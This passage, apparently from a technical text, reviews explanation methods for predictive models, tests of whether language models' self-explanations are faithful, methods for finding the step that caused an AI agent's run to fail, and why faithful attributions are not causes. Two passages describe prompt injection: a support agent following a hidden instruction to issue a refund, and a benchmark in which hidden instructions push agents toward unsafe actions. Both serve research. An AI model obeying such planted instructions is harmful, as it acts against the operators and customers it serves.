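The last and easiest test is to explain the same prediction with a second method. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, compared five explanation methods on models that predict whether students will pass or fail an online course. They used a separate bidirectional LSTM for each of five courses at the Swiss university EPFL. The inputs to each model were 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as time spent on problems, videos watched and the pause between two attempts at a quiz. The comparison used 100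 students from each course, half of whom had failed.

The methods include LIME and two that estimate Shapley values, KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP. DiCE searches for small changes to the record that would reverse the prediction, and CEM searches for features that must stay absent for the prediction to stay the same.

The two Shapley methods gave similar results, and DiCE's were fairly close to them. LIME's were far from those of all the other methods. For one course in digital signal processing, LIME identified a few measures from the second half of the course as important, while CEM also identified behaviour in the first week. When Swamy and colleagues plotted the explanations from all five courses together, the points grouped by method, not by course. A teacher's view of why students fail would therefore have depended more on the explanation method than on the course.

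Swamy and colleagues then tested the explanations against an outside standard, a map from the instructor of the signal-processing course showing which weeks build on which. Week 5 requires skills from weeks 3 and 4, and week 9 requires skills from weeks 5 and 6. They trained new models to predict performance on the assignments in weeks 5 and 9, and checked whether LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM identified the required weeks as influential.

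For week 5, all three methods gave some credit to week 4. This is weak evidence that they found the prerequisite, because week 4 is also the week before. Week 9 is a better test because its required weeks don't come right before it. LIME credited weeks 7, 8 and 9 and missed the required weeks. PermutationSHAP gave most credit to weeks 8 and 9 and somewhat more than usual to week 6. CEM gave medium credit to only one measure, time spent on videos, in weeks 5 and 6. Recent behaviour explains most of the pattern.

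Even a clear result would not have shown which method was faithful. The map describes what students need to know, but the models' inputs recorded only what students did. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not use the prerequisites. If so, LIME's emphasis on recent weeks could be faithful, and a method that highlighted weeks 5 and 6 would have given a plausible but incorrect explanation.

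### What disagreement proves

Researchers differ on how to interpret disagreement between explanation methods. Wei and colleagues hold that all methods should give the same result for the same model and input, so they treat disagreement as a fault to be fixed. Arends and colleagues use similarity between methods to describe how the methods relate, not to measure faithfulness. In their study, methods with related formulas mostly agreed, with correlations of up to 0.96, while methods from different families hardly agreed.

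The earlier hand calculations support Arends and colleagues, since four methods gave different but correct numbers for the same three readings. Methods that measure different things can disagree without any of them being unfaithful. Because they disagree, though, no single list can be called *the* inputs the model used unless someone says what "used" means.

Disagreement is more serious when two methods estimate the same quantity. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both approximate Shapley values, yet in Turbé and colleagues' tests KernelSHAP was often no better than chance, while Shapley value sampling was almost always the best method. Exact calculations with the same reference values would have given identical results, so at least one of the approximations was far off. KernelSHAP is more likely to be the inaccurate one, because it has to fit hundreds of attributions from a limited number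 of model runs. Running it again with more samples and checking whether the list of influential inputs changes would reveal the error without a second method.

Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead. Integrated Gradients and occlusion behaved almost identically in the first turbofan test, but both compare the engine's readings with a window of zeros. If zeros are a poor stand-in for a missing reading, both methods share the same error, and so does the deletion test that confirms them.

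## Explanations from language models and of failed agent runs

A language model that predicts a failure can also explain its prediction in words, without gradients, reference inputs or a separate explanation method. An engineer could give it the pump's 30 hours of readings and the maintenance log, ask for the risk of failure, and read in the reply that the temperature rise at hour 12 was the main reason. But the model generates both the prediction and the explanation as text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the temperature rise affected the prediction.

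### Changing what the explanation cites

As in a deletion test, an analyst can change only the factor that an explanation cites and check whether the prediction changes too.

*TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on ten language models, using share prices with company news and motorway traffic with incident reports. In the traffic task, a model reads a report of an incident, such as a broken-down vehicle blocking a lane, along with the speed, flow and sensor occupancy at twelve points in the preceding hour. It predicts whether the extra disruption will be minimal, moderate or severe, and explains its answer.

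The researchers then keep the report and substitute a different traffic history, for example one in which the road was already congested, so that the correct answer under the benchmark's rules changes. There are 436 such pairs, and another 110 in which they keep the history and change the event. The model answers each version separately and isn't told that the two are paired.

The citation rate is the share of pairs in which at least one of the two explanations mentions the changed factor. The support rate is the share of those pairs in which both predictions match the benchmark's answers. When the traffic series was changed, DeepSeek v4 Flash had a citation rate of 94.1% (128 of 136 pairs) but a support rate of only 18.8% (24 of 128). The table gives both rates, in percent, for pairs that differ in the traffic series.

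| Model | Traffic, cited | Traffic, supported | Finance, cited | Finance, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 94.1 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.9 | 21.6 | 11.0 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.3 | 8.9 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.3 | 9.2 | 38.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 11.0 | 39.3 | 16.1 |

When the event changed instead, most models cited it every time. GPT-5.4 did so in both domains, but its support rate was 5% for finance and 63% for traffic. How often a model mentions a factor therefore does not reliably show whether its predictions follow that factor.

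In one finance pair, the 30-day price history is the same but the news changes from an analyst's downgrade to an upgrade. MiniMax-M3 described the downgrade as negative and the upgrade as positive, but predicted a strong fall both times.

### Predictions that move without earning support

Most unsupported pairs are harder to interpret than that one, because a pair counts as supported only if both answers are correct. Suppose the right answers for two traffic histories are "moderate" and "severe", and a model answers "minimal" and "moderate". Its prediction changed with the traffic, as its explanation implied, but the pair counts as unsupported. A model that ignored the series and always gave the same answer would score zero, since the two right answers always differ. The 24 supported pairs are therefore some evidence that the series affected DeepSeek v4 Flash's predictions. The support rate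 doesn't show in how many of the other 104 pairs the prediction changed.

Other results from the same study suggest that the traffic series affects these models' answers. The models were often as accurate with the series alone as with both the series and the incident report. When DeepSeek v4 Flash was given two scenarios side by side and only had to judge whether the disruption should increase, decrease or stay the same, it was right for 83% of the series changes. Matching the benchmark's categories is also hard for people. On a sample of traffic pairs, three human annotators got both answers right for 47% of the pairs, compared with 30% for the best model.

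The evidence that models neglect the series is stronger in finance. A model that gives the same answer to both versions of a pair, and is always right about one of them, gets half of all versions right but no whole pairs. If its successes at that accuracy were independent, it would get 25% of pairs right. Gemini 3.5 Flash came close to this pattern, getting 48% of versions right but only 7% of pairs, compared with the 23% expected under independence. All ten models got fewer finance pairs right than independence would predict, by 6 to 16 percentage points. However, most of them cited the price series in fewer than half of the finance pairs, so they claimed to use it less often.

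An input can also affect a prediction without changing its category. If hiding the traffic series lowers the probability of "severe" from 0.9 to 0.6, the series contributed to the answer even though the answer stays the same. Gong and colleagues measured such shifts in two open models before and after further training on ordinary predictions. The training made the models' confidence more sensitive to some inputs, but didn't consistently improve their results on the pairs.

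### Explanations that help predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different test. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their experiments, a model reads a short profile, for example of a patient or an employee. It answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer for another real profile that differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

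The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 75% to 82%, it removes 7 of the 25 percentage points of error, a gain of 28%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of profiles, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The observers were five language models, so the results do not show how much the explanations would help people. Each profile is a single description without a history, so no explanation had to identify an earlier hour or event.

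Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one road dilemma, GPT-5.2 kept a car on course, killing four men, when swerving would have killed four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal, but it swerved when the two groups were swapped.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other four families. They take the consistent advantage of self-explanations as evidence that models have some privileged self-knowledge. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, so much of it seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for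 that answer. Those reasons may still be accurate, since models trained on similar text may give similar weight to a patient's age or chest pain.

These gains are compatible with the low support rates in TimeLitmus. Mayne and colleagues compare the observer's guess with the model's answer, whether or not it is correct, whereas Gong and colleagues compare the model's answers with a benchmark. A model that rates every incident one category too mild could give faithful explanations and be easy to predict, yet have a support rate of zero.

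The two studies also use different cases. Gong and colleagues count only pairs in which the answer should change, while Mayne and colleagues average over similar profiles, including those for which the model's answer stays the same. Explanations can improve an observer's average accuracy even if many of them fail. In the example above, the observer still gets 18 of every 100 cases wrong, and those could include every case in which the model cited a factor that its answer did not follow. An engineer might therefore learn something from a model's explanations about how it generally judges pumps, but to find out whether the temperature rise mattered to today's alert, she still has to change the temperature and ask again.

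### Finding the decisive step in a failed run

After an AI agent fails, its developer wants to know which step of the run caused the failure. Explaining an attention-based failure alert means explaining a predictor's score, but a failed run may not involve a predictor. Saying that step 7 was responsible means that the agent would have succeeded if step 7 had gone differently, which is a claim about the run itself.

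Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a dataset for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. An error counts as decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and if several errors qualify, the earliest is the answer. Three experts labelled the failures by reading and discussing the logs, which took them 84 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before reaching a consensus.

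The definition is open to some dispute because it keeps the steps before the corrected one and adjusts the later steps "accordingly to ensure correctness". Under a literal reading, correcting a harmless slip at step 2 could count as rescuing the run, because the adjustments would also fix the real mistake at step 7. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistake. Their procedure did not include rerunning the agents with that mistake corrected, so the labels are the experts' judgements about what would have happened.

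Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the same steps. A model either read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it identified a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives average accuracy in percent for GPT-4o, over two kinds of system and with or without access to the task's correct answer.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
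|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |

Reading the whole log identified the right agent more than half the time, but found the right step less often than random guessing. The best method for finding steps was less than three percentage points better than guessing. These averages combine short and long logs, which gave different results. Algorithm-generated systems produced logs of at most ten steps, where a random guess was right 19% of the time. For a hand-built system with logs of up to 130 steps, guessing was right 4% of the time and the step-by-step method 7% to 9%. On the longest of these logs, the accuracy of all the methods was close to zero.

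OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, raised step accuracy on the hand-built system to 13.8%, while DeepSeek R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

A developer often doesn't need to know the exact step. When a prediction within five steps of the labelled one counted as correct, the method that reads the whole log was right 43% of the time on the hand-built system. All three methods also identified that system's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failure. Counts over many runs may therefore help a developer decide which component to improve first, even if the answer for a single run is unreliable.

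### What later work does differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, review the work that followed. They describe Who&When Pro (2026), which replays the opening of a recorded run exactly and then inserts one error. This produced 12,326 labels with known error locations. The approach resembles planting a signal in synthetic data and has similar limits. An inserted error may be easier to spot than one the agent makes itself, and it caused the failure only if the run would have succeeded without it.

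Other recent methods still rely on reading the log. AgentLocate (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would reverse the outcome, but its language-model judge estimates this from the log without making the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that one cannot tell from a finished log whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. For example, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) sorts failures into 14 types, but reports that one of them, failed verification, is also frequent in successful runs. An agent that skips a check and then fails may therefore have failed for another reason.

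Several methods test a suspected step by changing the run there and letting it continue. DoVer (2025) edits a plan or message at a saved step, and REFLECT (2026) inserts a message that repairs the suspected error. Such a repair can rescue a run even if the agent did nothing wrong at that step, especially if the message gives away the answer. REFLECT therefore also tries placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step. If those rescue the run just as often, the rescue is weak evidence that the suspected step caused the failure.

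### Redrawing a step and running forward

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, avoids having to write a correction. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call carries out the harm, but the agent decided to issue the refund one step earlier.

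To test a step, the method keeps all earlier steps as they were, has the same language model choose that step again, and continues the run to its end. Because the model's choices are partly random, the method repeats this many times and counts how many runs end badly. If 30% of the new runs end in a wrongful refund, choosing the step again has lowered the chance of a wrongful refund by 0.70, from 1 in the observed run to 0.30. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves those with real side effects out of scope, because rerunning a step with real tools could issue the refund again.

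As with occlusion, effects measured one step at a time can add up to more than the total effect. In one of Shah's synthetic tests, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing both lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Redrawing only one step lowers the chance by 0.70, so the two separate effects add up to 1.40. The Shapley value averages this 0.70 with the step's effect when the other has already been redrawn, 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. This gives each step 0.455, for a total of 0.91. Shah's replay estimates were 0.44 and 0.45.

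Long runs pose a further problem because redrawing one step also redraws everything after it. An early step with no influence can then appear important because a decisive step comes later. Shah addresses this by naming the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero, which is the last point at which redrawing could rescue the run.

### A chain of four steps

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, works through the problem with an artificial run of four steps. Each step has the value 0 or 1:

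- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1 is a coin flip that stands for retrieving information.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is half of step 1 plus half of step 3:

y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃

In the observed run, the steps are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so y is 1. The effect of a step is the average outcome after redrawing it, minus 1.

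Suppose we redraw step 0 and everything after it. Step 1 is then 1 only half the time, and so is step 3, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the effect is −0.50. Redrawing from step 1 gives the same average and effect, so the useless step 0 gets the same score as the decisive step 1. If we redraw from step 2 or step 3, step 1 stays at 1 and step 3 is 1 with probability 0.9. The average outcome is then 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so both steps score −0.05.

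Mahale proves that steps 0 and 1 tie in every possible run of this chain, so more replays can't separate them and only measure the same number more precisely.

The alternative is to hold the later randomness fixed. A computer makes each random choice by drawing a number, and the method stores and reuses these numbers. Step 3 copies step 1 whenever its number is below 0.9, and in the observed run it drew 0.77. Redrawing step 0 now changes nothing, because step 1 reuses its own number and comes out as 1 again. Redrawing step 1 gives 0 half the time, and step 3 copies it, so the average outcome is still 0.5.

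| Step | Role | Later randomness redrawn | Later randomness held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale also ran Shah's rule on 60 simulated runs of the chain. The rule selected step 3 every time, but with randomness held fixed, step 1 had the largest effect in 52 of the runs. Mahale treats neither answer as a mistake. Shah's rule finds the point at which the outcome became inevitable, and the other method finds the step whose own choice most affected the outcome. A developer may need to look at the tool call to block the harmful action, and at the retrieval to prevent the bad decision.

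### Zero effect from a step that acted

With the later randomness held fixed, a step without influence always scores zero, but a decisive step can too. Suppose step 3 had drawn 0.95 in a run where step 1 was 1. Step 3 would then have been 0, the opposite of step 1, and the outcome would have been 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If we redraw step 1 and get 0, step 3 uses the same 0.95 and becomes 1, so the outcome is again 0.5. The effect of step 1 is zero because its influence through step 3 cancels its direct influence.

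We can measure the direct influence of step 1 by redrawing it while keeping step 3 at its observed value of 0. The outcome is then 0.5 or 0, averaging 0.25, so the direct effect is −0.25. This cancellation occurs in one run in ten, and redrawing the later randomness gives zero for step 1 in those runs too.

The two paths cancel exactly only if they have equal weight, but they can still partly cancel if their weights differ. If step 1 had a weight of 0.6 and step 3 a weight of 0.4, the same unlucky draw would give step 1 an effect of −0.10, although its direct effect would be −0.30.

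A step can also score zero because redrawing it always returns the same action. If step 3 always copied step 1, its measured effect would be zero even though half of the outcome passes through it. Mahale recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differs from the original. If it never differs, the replay hasn't tested the step's effect. The same problem would occur with a language model that assigns almost all probability to one action, and the developer would have to force a different action to measure the effect.

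Randomness is also harder to hold fixed for a real agent than for the chain. Once a redrawn step changes the conversation, the model reads different text at the next step, so the same random number may select a different word. Mahale specified an experiment on a live system but did not run it, and Shah's checks against known answers also used synthetic models. Their results show how replay methods can succeed or fail, but not how accurate the methods are on real failures.

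### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should support the claim with an executed counterfactual. The developer restores the agent and its environment to a saved point in the run, changes only the part of the history that supposedly caused the failure, and lets the agent continue. For comparison, the developer also continues the run from the same point with the history unchanged.

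The developer can change the history by repairing an error, attributing the same words to a different source, substituting harmless text of the same length, or inserting an error that never occurred. Such changes have had large effects in some published experiments. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models were more likely to correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as their own thought. The correction rate rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

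Editing an agent's history does not undo its actions. Suppose an agent deletes a file at step 5 and fails at step 9 because the file is missing. If a developer removes the deletion from the history, the agent will still fail to find the file. To measure the deletion's full effect, the developer has to restart the run before step 5 or restore the file as well.

The proposal asks for two things in a report:

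1. **Evidence for the attribution.** This can be the results of continuing the run with the suspected cause removed, replaced or attributed to another source, repeated several times unless exact replay is possible. A method that estimates the cause without rerunning each case is acceptable if its developers have tested it on a representative set of executed cases and report its calibration and uncertainty.
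2. **Evidence that the replay works.** The report should state how often a restored run with an unchanged history agrees with the original. Depending on the claim, this means exact agreement or similar rates of some outcome, within a margin chosen in advance. The report should also show that the check can detect a difference when there is one.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers that analyse agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp's review, no existing replay method reports how well its restored runs match the originals.

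They support the proposal with two measurements. One uses 24,000 runs from a safety benchmark in which hidden instructions try to make agents act unsafely. The instruction arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the unsafe runs, but the benchmark's designers had placed it there in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. The high share therefore does not show that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with a higher risk, a lower risk or no difference.

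The other measurement tests whether a restored run repeats the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and made five copies of each. The copies of each state agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so every copy restarted from the same wrong position, and comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the error. Saving that position removed all the differences.

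This is good evidence that copies should be checked against the original run, but weaker evidence that faulty replays lead to wrong attributions. A fixed program chose the actions in place of a language model, and it retried failed tools, so the final result was the same in every state. Neither measurement applies the proposed standard to an actual agent failure, so neither shows that the standard would identify causes more accurately.

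Exact agreement may also be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers. In a small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, and none of four comparable replies matched the original. All 34 replies matched on a system they controlled. A developer who uses a hosted model would therefore have to continue both the changed and the unchanged history many times and compare how often each fails.

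## Why a faithful attribution is not a cause of the failure

Acting on an explanation of a model's prediction can make failures more common, even if the explanation matches the model perfectly. A developer can return an agent run to a saved state, change one step and see whether the run still fails, but an engineer can't do this with a pump. The engineer has only past records, a model trained on them and the explanation.

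### Inspections that predict failure and prevent it

Suppose a company has 1,000 pumps, 200 worn and 800 sound. Crews mostly inspect pumps that run roughly, so they inspect 160 of the worn pumps but only 80 of the sound ones.

| Pumps | Number | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn, inspected | 160 | 30% | 48 |
| Worn, not inspected | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Sound, inspected | 80 | 3% | 2.4 |
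| Sound, not inspected | 720 | 5% | 36 |

Inspection lowers the failure rate of both worn and unworn pumps. Yet 21% of inspected pumps fail (50.4 of 240), compared with 7.4% of uninspected pumps (56 of 760), because inspected pumps are much more likely to be worn. Two-thirds of them are, compared with about one in nineteen uninspected pumps.

A model that receives the inspection log but no measure of wear should therefore predict 21% after an inspection and 7.4% otherwise. The average over all pumps is 10.6%, so an inspection gets an attribution of +10.4 percentage points. This attribution is faithful, because deleting the entry from the log lowers the prediction to 7.4%.

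A manager who thinks inspections cause failures might stop them. Every worn pump would then have a 50% chance of failing and every sound pump a 5% chance, which would raise the expected failures from about 106 to 140. Inspecting every pump would lower them to 84. Stopping inspections would also make the model inaccurate, because with none in the log it would predict a 7.4% chance of failure for every pump, or 74 failures in total.

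The documentation of SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, warns against treating attributions as causes. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues describe how easily people move from using these tools to explain a model to using them to decide what to change in the world.

### How an input can predict without causing

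Wear makes both inspections and failures more likely. Statisticians call this confounding, and it can occur without a human action such as an inspection. In the earlier example of the loose sensor lead, a pump's age led to both bad wiring and breakdowns. Fixing the lead would stop the temperature jumps in the data but would not make the pump last longer.

Inspections are a more dangerous case because crews carry them out when they suspect trouble. If inspections work, removing them does harm. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) describes this problem in industrial records, where machines more prone to failure may have received more maintenance. The same problem occurs in medical records because doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients.

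An input can also be an early symptom. A cracked bearing vibrates before it seizes, so vibration predicts the failure, but the crack causes both. If a technician moved the sensor to a mount that absorbed the vibration, the predicted risk would fall, but the crack would keep growing.

Sometimes the mere existence of a record is informative. A nurse who thinks a patient looks unwell may order an extra blood test. The order then predicts deterioration even if the result is normal, but cancelling the test would not help the patient.

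*Feature salience* (2026) explains that a model can use an association equally well whether the input causes the outcome, the outcome causes the input, or something else causes both. An attribution method applied to the trained model therefore does not distinguish these cases.

An input can even receive credit when it has no association with the outcome on its own. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Glucose rises with the carbohydrates in the breakfast and is 40 units higher if the patient has diabetes:

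G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

Here G is glucose, C is carbohydrate intake, Y is 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. For a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 99% if C is 20, 21% if C is 60, and less than 0.1% if C is 100. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so an accurate model gives carbohydrates a negative attribution, even though a large breakfast does not protect against diabetes. Similarly, a pump model might predict a lower probability of failure under a heavy load because the load explains a hot bearing.

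The opposite mistake is to overlook a real cause because it has no attribution. Suppose misalignment damages a pump only by heating the bearing. If a model already receives the bearing temperature, alignment data won't improve its predictions. A faithful attribution therefore assigns alignment no importance, although realigning the pump would prevent failures. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in simulated data, where an upstream cause had low importance for the predictive model but a large effect on the outcome.

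### A priest's visit in intensive care

In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) trained an LSTM to predict deaths in hospital from 21,143 intensive-care stays, 13.2% of which ended in death. They deliberately skipped the usual step of selecting medically relevant variables. The model received nearly 5,000 types of event, including laboratory results, vital signs and notes on care, and missing readings counted as events of their own. After 48 hours of data, in 85% of pairs made up of one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died.

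The model also learned a weight for each event, which ranked the events by importance. Deasy and colleagues found that a visit by a priest, a record of whether staff should attempt resuscitation, and the assignment of consent to a next of kin were all highly indicative of death. These events happen because staff or relatives already expect the patient to die, so preventing the priest's visit would not save the patient.

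The ranking comes from weights inside the model, and as with attention weights, a large weight does not guarantee a large effect on the output. But a perfect attribution method could have produced the same list, because the model can use a visit that predicts death.

Deasy and colleagues suggest that clinicians could ignore such obvious items and consider the next ones on the list. This works for a priest, because nobody would think a priest causes heart failure, but it is much harder for a blood test or a drug, which could be a cause, a treatment or a sign of worry. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, warn that clinicians may wrongly read such explanations as causal.

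*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) raises a different concern about the priest. If the pattern of religious visits changes, the model may misjudge patients' chances, and medical teams may act too slowly or unnecessarily. The explanation is useful even though the visit does not cause the outcome, because it shows the hospital that the model's accuracy depends on the pattern of visits.

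### Why more accuracy and more faithfulness do not help

Oh and Jin argue that the problem does not shrink as models and explanations improve. An accuracy check compares a model's predictions with outcomes, and a faithfulness check compares an explanation with the model. Neither tests how the outcomes came about, so even perfect results on both do not justify a claim about causes.

In the first of three cases, networks learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays but relied partly on the letters that mark the left or right side of the image. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which left different traces in them. When researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, which showed that the networks did rely on the markers. At new hospitals, the networks lost about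 half their performance.

In that case, more testing exposed the problem. In the second case, a misleading input accompanies the disease everywhere researchers can test, as the position of the patient's body might. A model that uses the position and one that uses the disease then make identical predictions on all available data. Telling the models apart would require a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. No such patient turns up by chance, so researchers have to know enough about the disease and the imaging to create or find an example.

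The third case has no misleading inputs. Two models agree with reality on every possible input, but only one of them works the way reality does. Both models can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who happens to have the right model will believe something true, but only by luck, because with the other model she would have had the same grounds for believing a wrong explanation of reality.

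A second company could have the same inspection and failure records as the one described above, even if its inspections cause failures. Its crews choose pumps at random, all its pumps are equally worn, and opening a pump lets in dirt that damages it, raising the failure rate from 7.4% to 21%. Each company has 240 inspected pumps with about 50 failures and 760 others with 56, so both would train the same model and get the same attribution. But stopping inspections would raise total failures to 140 at the first company and lower them to 74 at the second. A manager with only the model and these records could not determine which of the two companies she works for.

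### Can the explanations at least suggest hypotheses?

Oh and Jin partly accept that scientists can use explanations to find ideas worth testing, without first proving those ideas. They distinguish claims about how something actually works from claims about how it might work, and allow that an explanation can support the second kind. But they argue that the explanation still needs outside support, such as existing theory, evidence from similar systems or a practical way to test the idea. Without that support, researchers cannot tell a promising idea from an accident of the training data.

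The reply works reasonably well for the pumps. The attribution gives the engineer a reason to look more closely at inspections. She can think of two explanations, that inspections damage pumps or that crews choose to inspect pumps that already have problems, and she might find out which is right by spending an afternoon with the crews. But she could have got the same idea from a simple table of failure rates.

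Simulations by Flaxman and colleagues provide some evidence on how well attributions suggest possible causes. They generated data from systems with known causes and compared several measures of importance with the true effect of changing each input. Across eight settings, with 500 systems in each, Shapley values had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.64 with the true effects. The plain correlation between each input and the outcome scored 0.52 to 0.64 on the same test, and Shapley values did not do better in any setting. Shapley values therefore gave some information about possible causes, but no more than a much simpler calculation. These systems had no time order, so the result may not carry over to sequence models, whose attributions can point to a particular hour that a simple correlation would miss.

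If most strong predictors of pump failure have turned out to be causes in the past, a faithful attribution makes a causal claim more likely to be true. This is consistent with Oh and Jin's argument, because that track record is outside evidence.

They also consider a developer who builds known causes into the model's structure, so that a faithful explanation has to describe them. They answer that the causal knowledge then comes from the developer's assumptions, and that such a model may still carry out each step differently from reality. An engineer should therefore ask where the assumptions came from. Any difference in the steps matters less to her, because she can decide whether to inspect a pump without knowing every detail of how it wears out.

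### Changing the log or changing the pump

Janzing and colleagues describe attributions as causal, but the effect they mean is the program's output, which they say is not a property of the outside world. They separate the real features of an object from the numbers the program receives, and treat the numbers as causes of the output. Their approach needs no knowledge of how the real features affect one another, and it works even if the outcome causes the features.

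For the pumps, deleting the inspection from the log causes the model's output to fall from 21% to 7.4%. This is a true causal claim about the software, but editing the log does not change the pump's condition. Sending a crew to the pump is a different action, whose effect depends on wear, bearings and dirt.

The two effects can coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose the model also receives an exact measure of wear and has learned all four failure rates in the table. Marginal replacement keeps the inspection and draws wear from the whole population, which gives

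0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3% = 8.4%

The same calculation without an inspection gives 14%. These are the failure rates the company would see if it inspected every pump or none. The calculation is also the standard correction for a common cause, known as back-door adjustment:

P(failure | do(inspect)) = Σ P(failure | inspect, w) P(w)

The sum runs over the levels of wear w, and "do" means that the company carries out the inspection regardless of wear.

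The match fails for wear itself. Marginal replacement gives worn pumps a risk of 45% because it draws their inspection status from all pumps, only 24% of which are inspected. If a pump became worn, crews would inspect it with 80% probability, and its risk would be 34%. Flaxman and colleagues note that marginal Shapley values have a causal meaning for the real outcome only if no input has a cause in the causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects.

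### Causal versions of Shapley values

The choice of replacement can even reverse the sign of the inspection's attribution. The table shows the model's output, in percent, for a worn pump that a crew has inspected.

| Inputs kept | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Inspection only | 8.4 | 21.0 |
| Wear only | 45.2 | 34.0 |
| Both | 30.0 | 30.0 |
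| Shapley value of the inspection | −8.7 | +3.2 |

Conditional replacement makes the inspection look harmful even though the model is given the exact amount of wear, because an inspection on its own is still evidence of wear.

*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) summarises three of the methods that add causal knowledge to the calculation. Asymmetric Shapley values allow only orders in which causes enter before their effects. If wear enters first, the inspection lowers the conditional output from 34% to 30%, so its attribution is −4. Causal Shapley values replace observed values with interventions, which gives the inspection −3.1. Do-Shapley values also use interventions and, according to Flaxman and colleagues, require the true causal model.

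Martin and Haufe designed their own version, cc-Shapley, to remove the false credit for breakfast. It measures the association between one input and the outcome while setting the other inputs by intervention. Setting the glucose level this way breaks its link with breakfast, so carbohydrates correctly get zero. But cc-Shapley still uses the observed value of the input under study instead of setting it by intervention. For the worn pump, it gives the inspection +3.2, the same as ordinary conditional values. Measuring how relevant an input is for predicting the outcome is a reasonable aim, but the result is not a sound basis for a manager's decisions about inspections.

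None of these refinements corrects for a common cause that is missing from the inputs. If wear is left out, the inspection is the only input, and asymmetric, causal and cc-Shapley values all return to +10.4. Martin and Haufe state that their method assumes no hidden common causes.

### What would justify a causal reading

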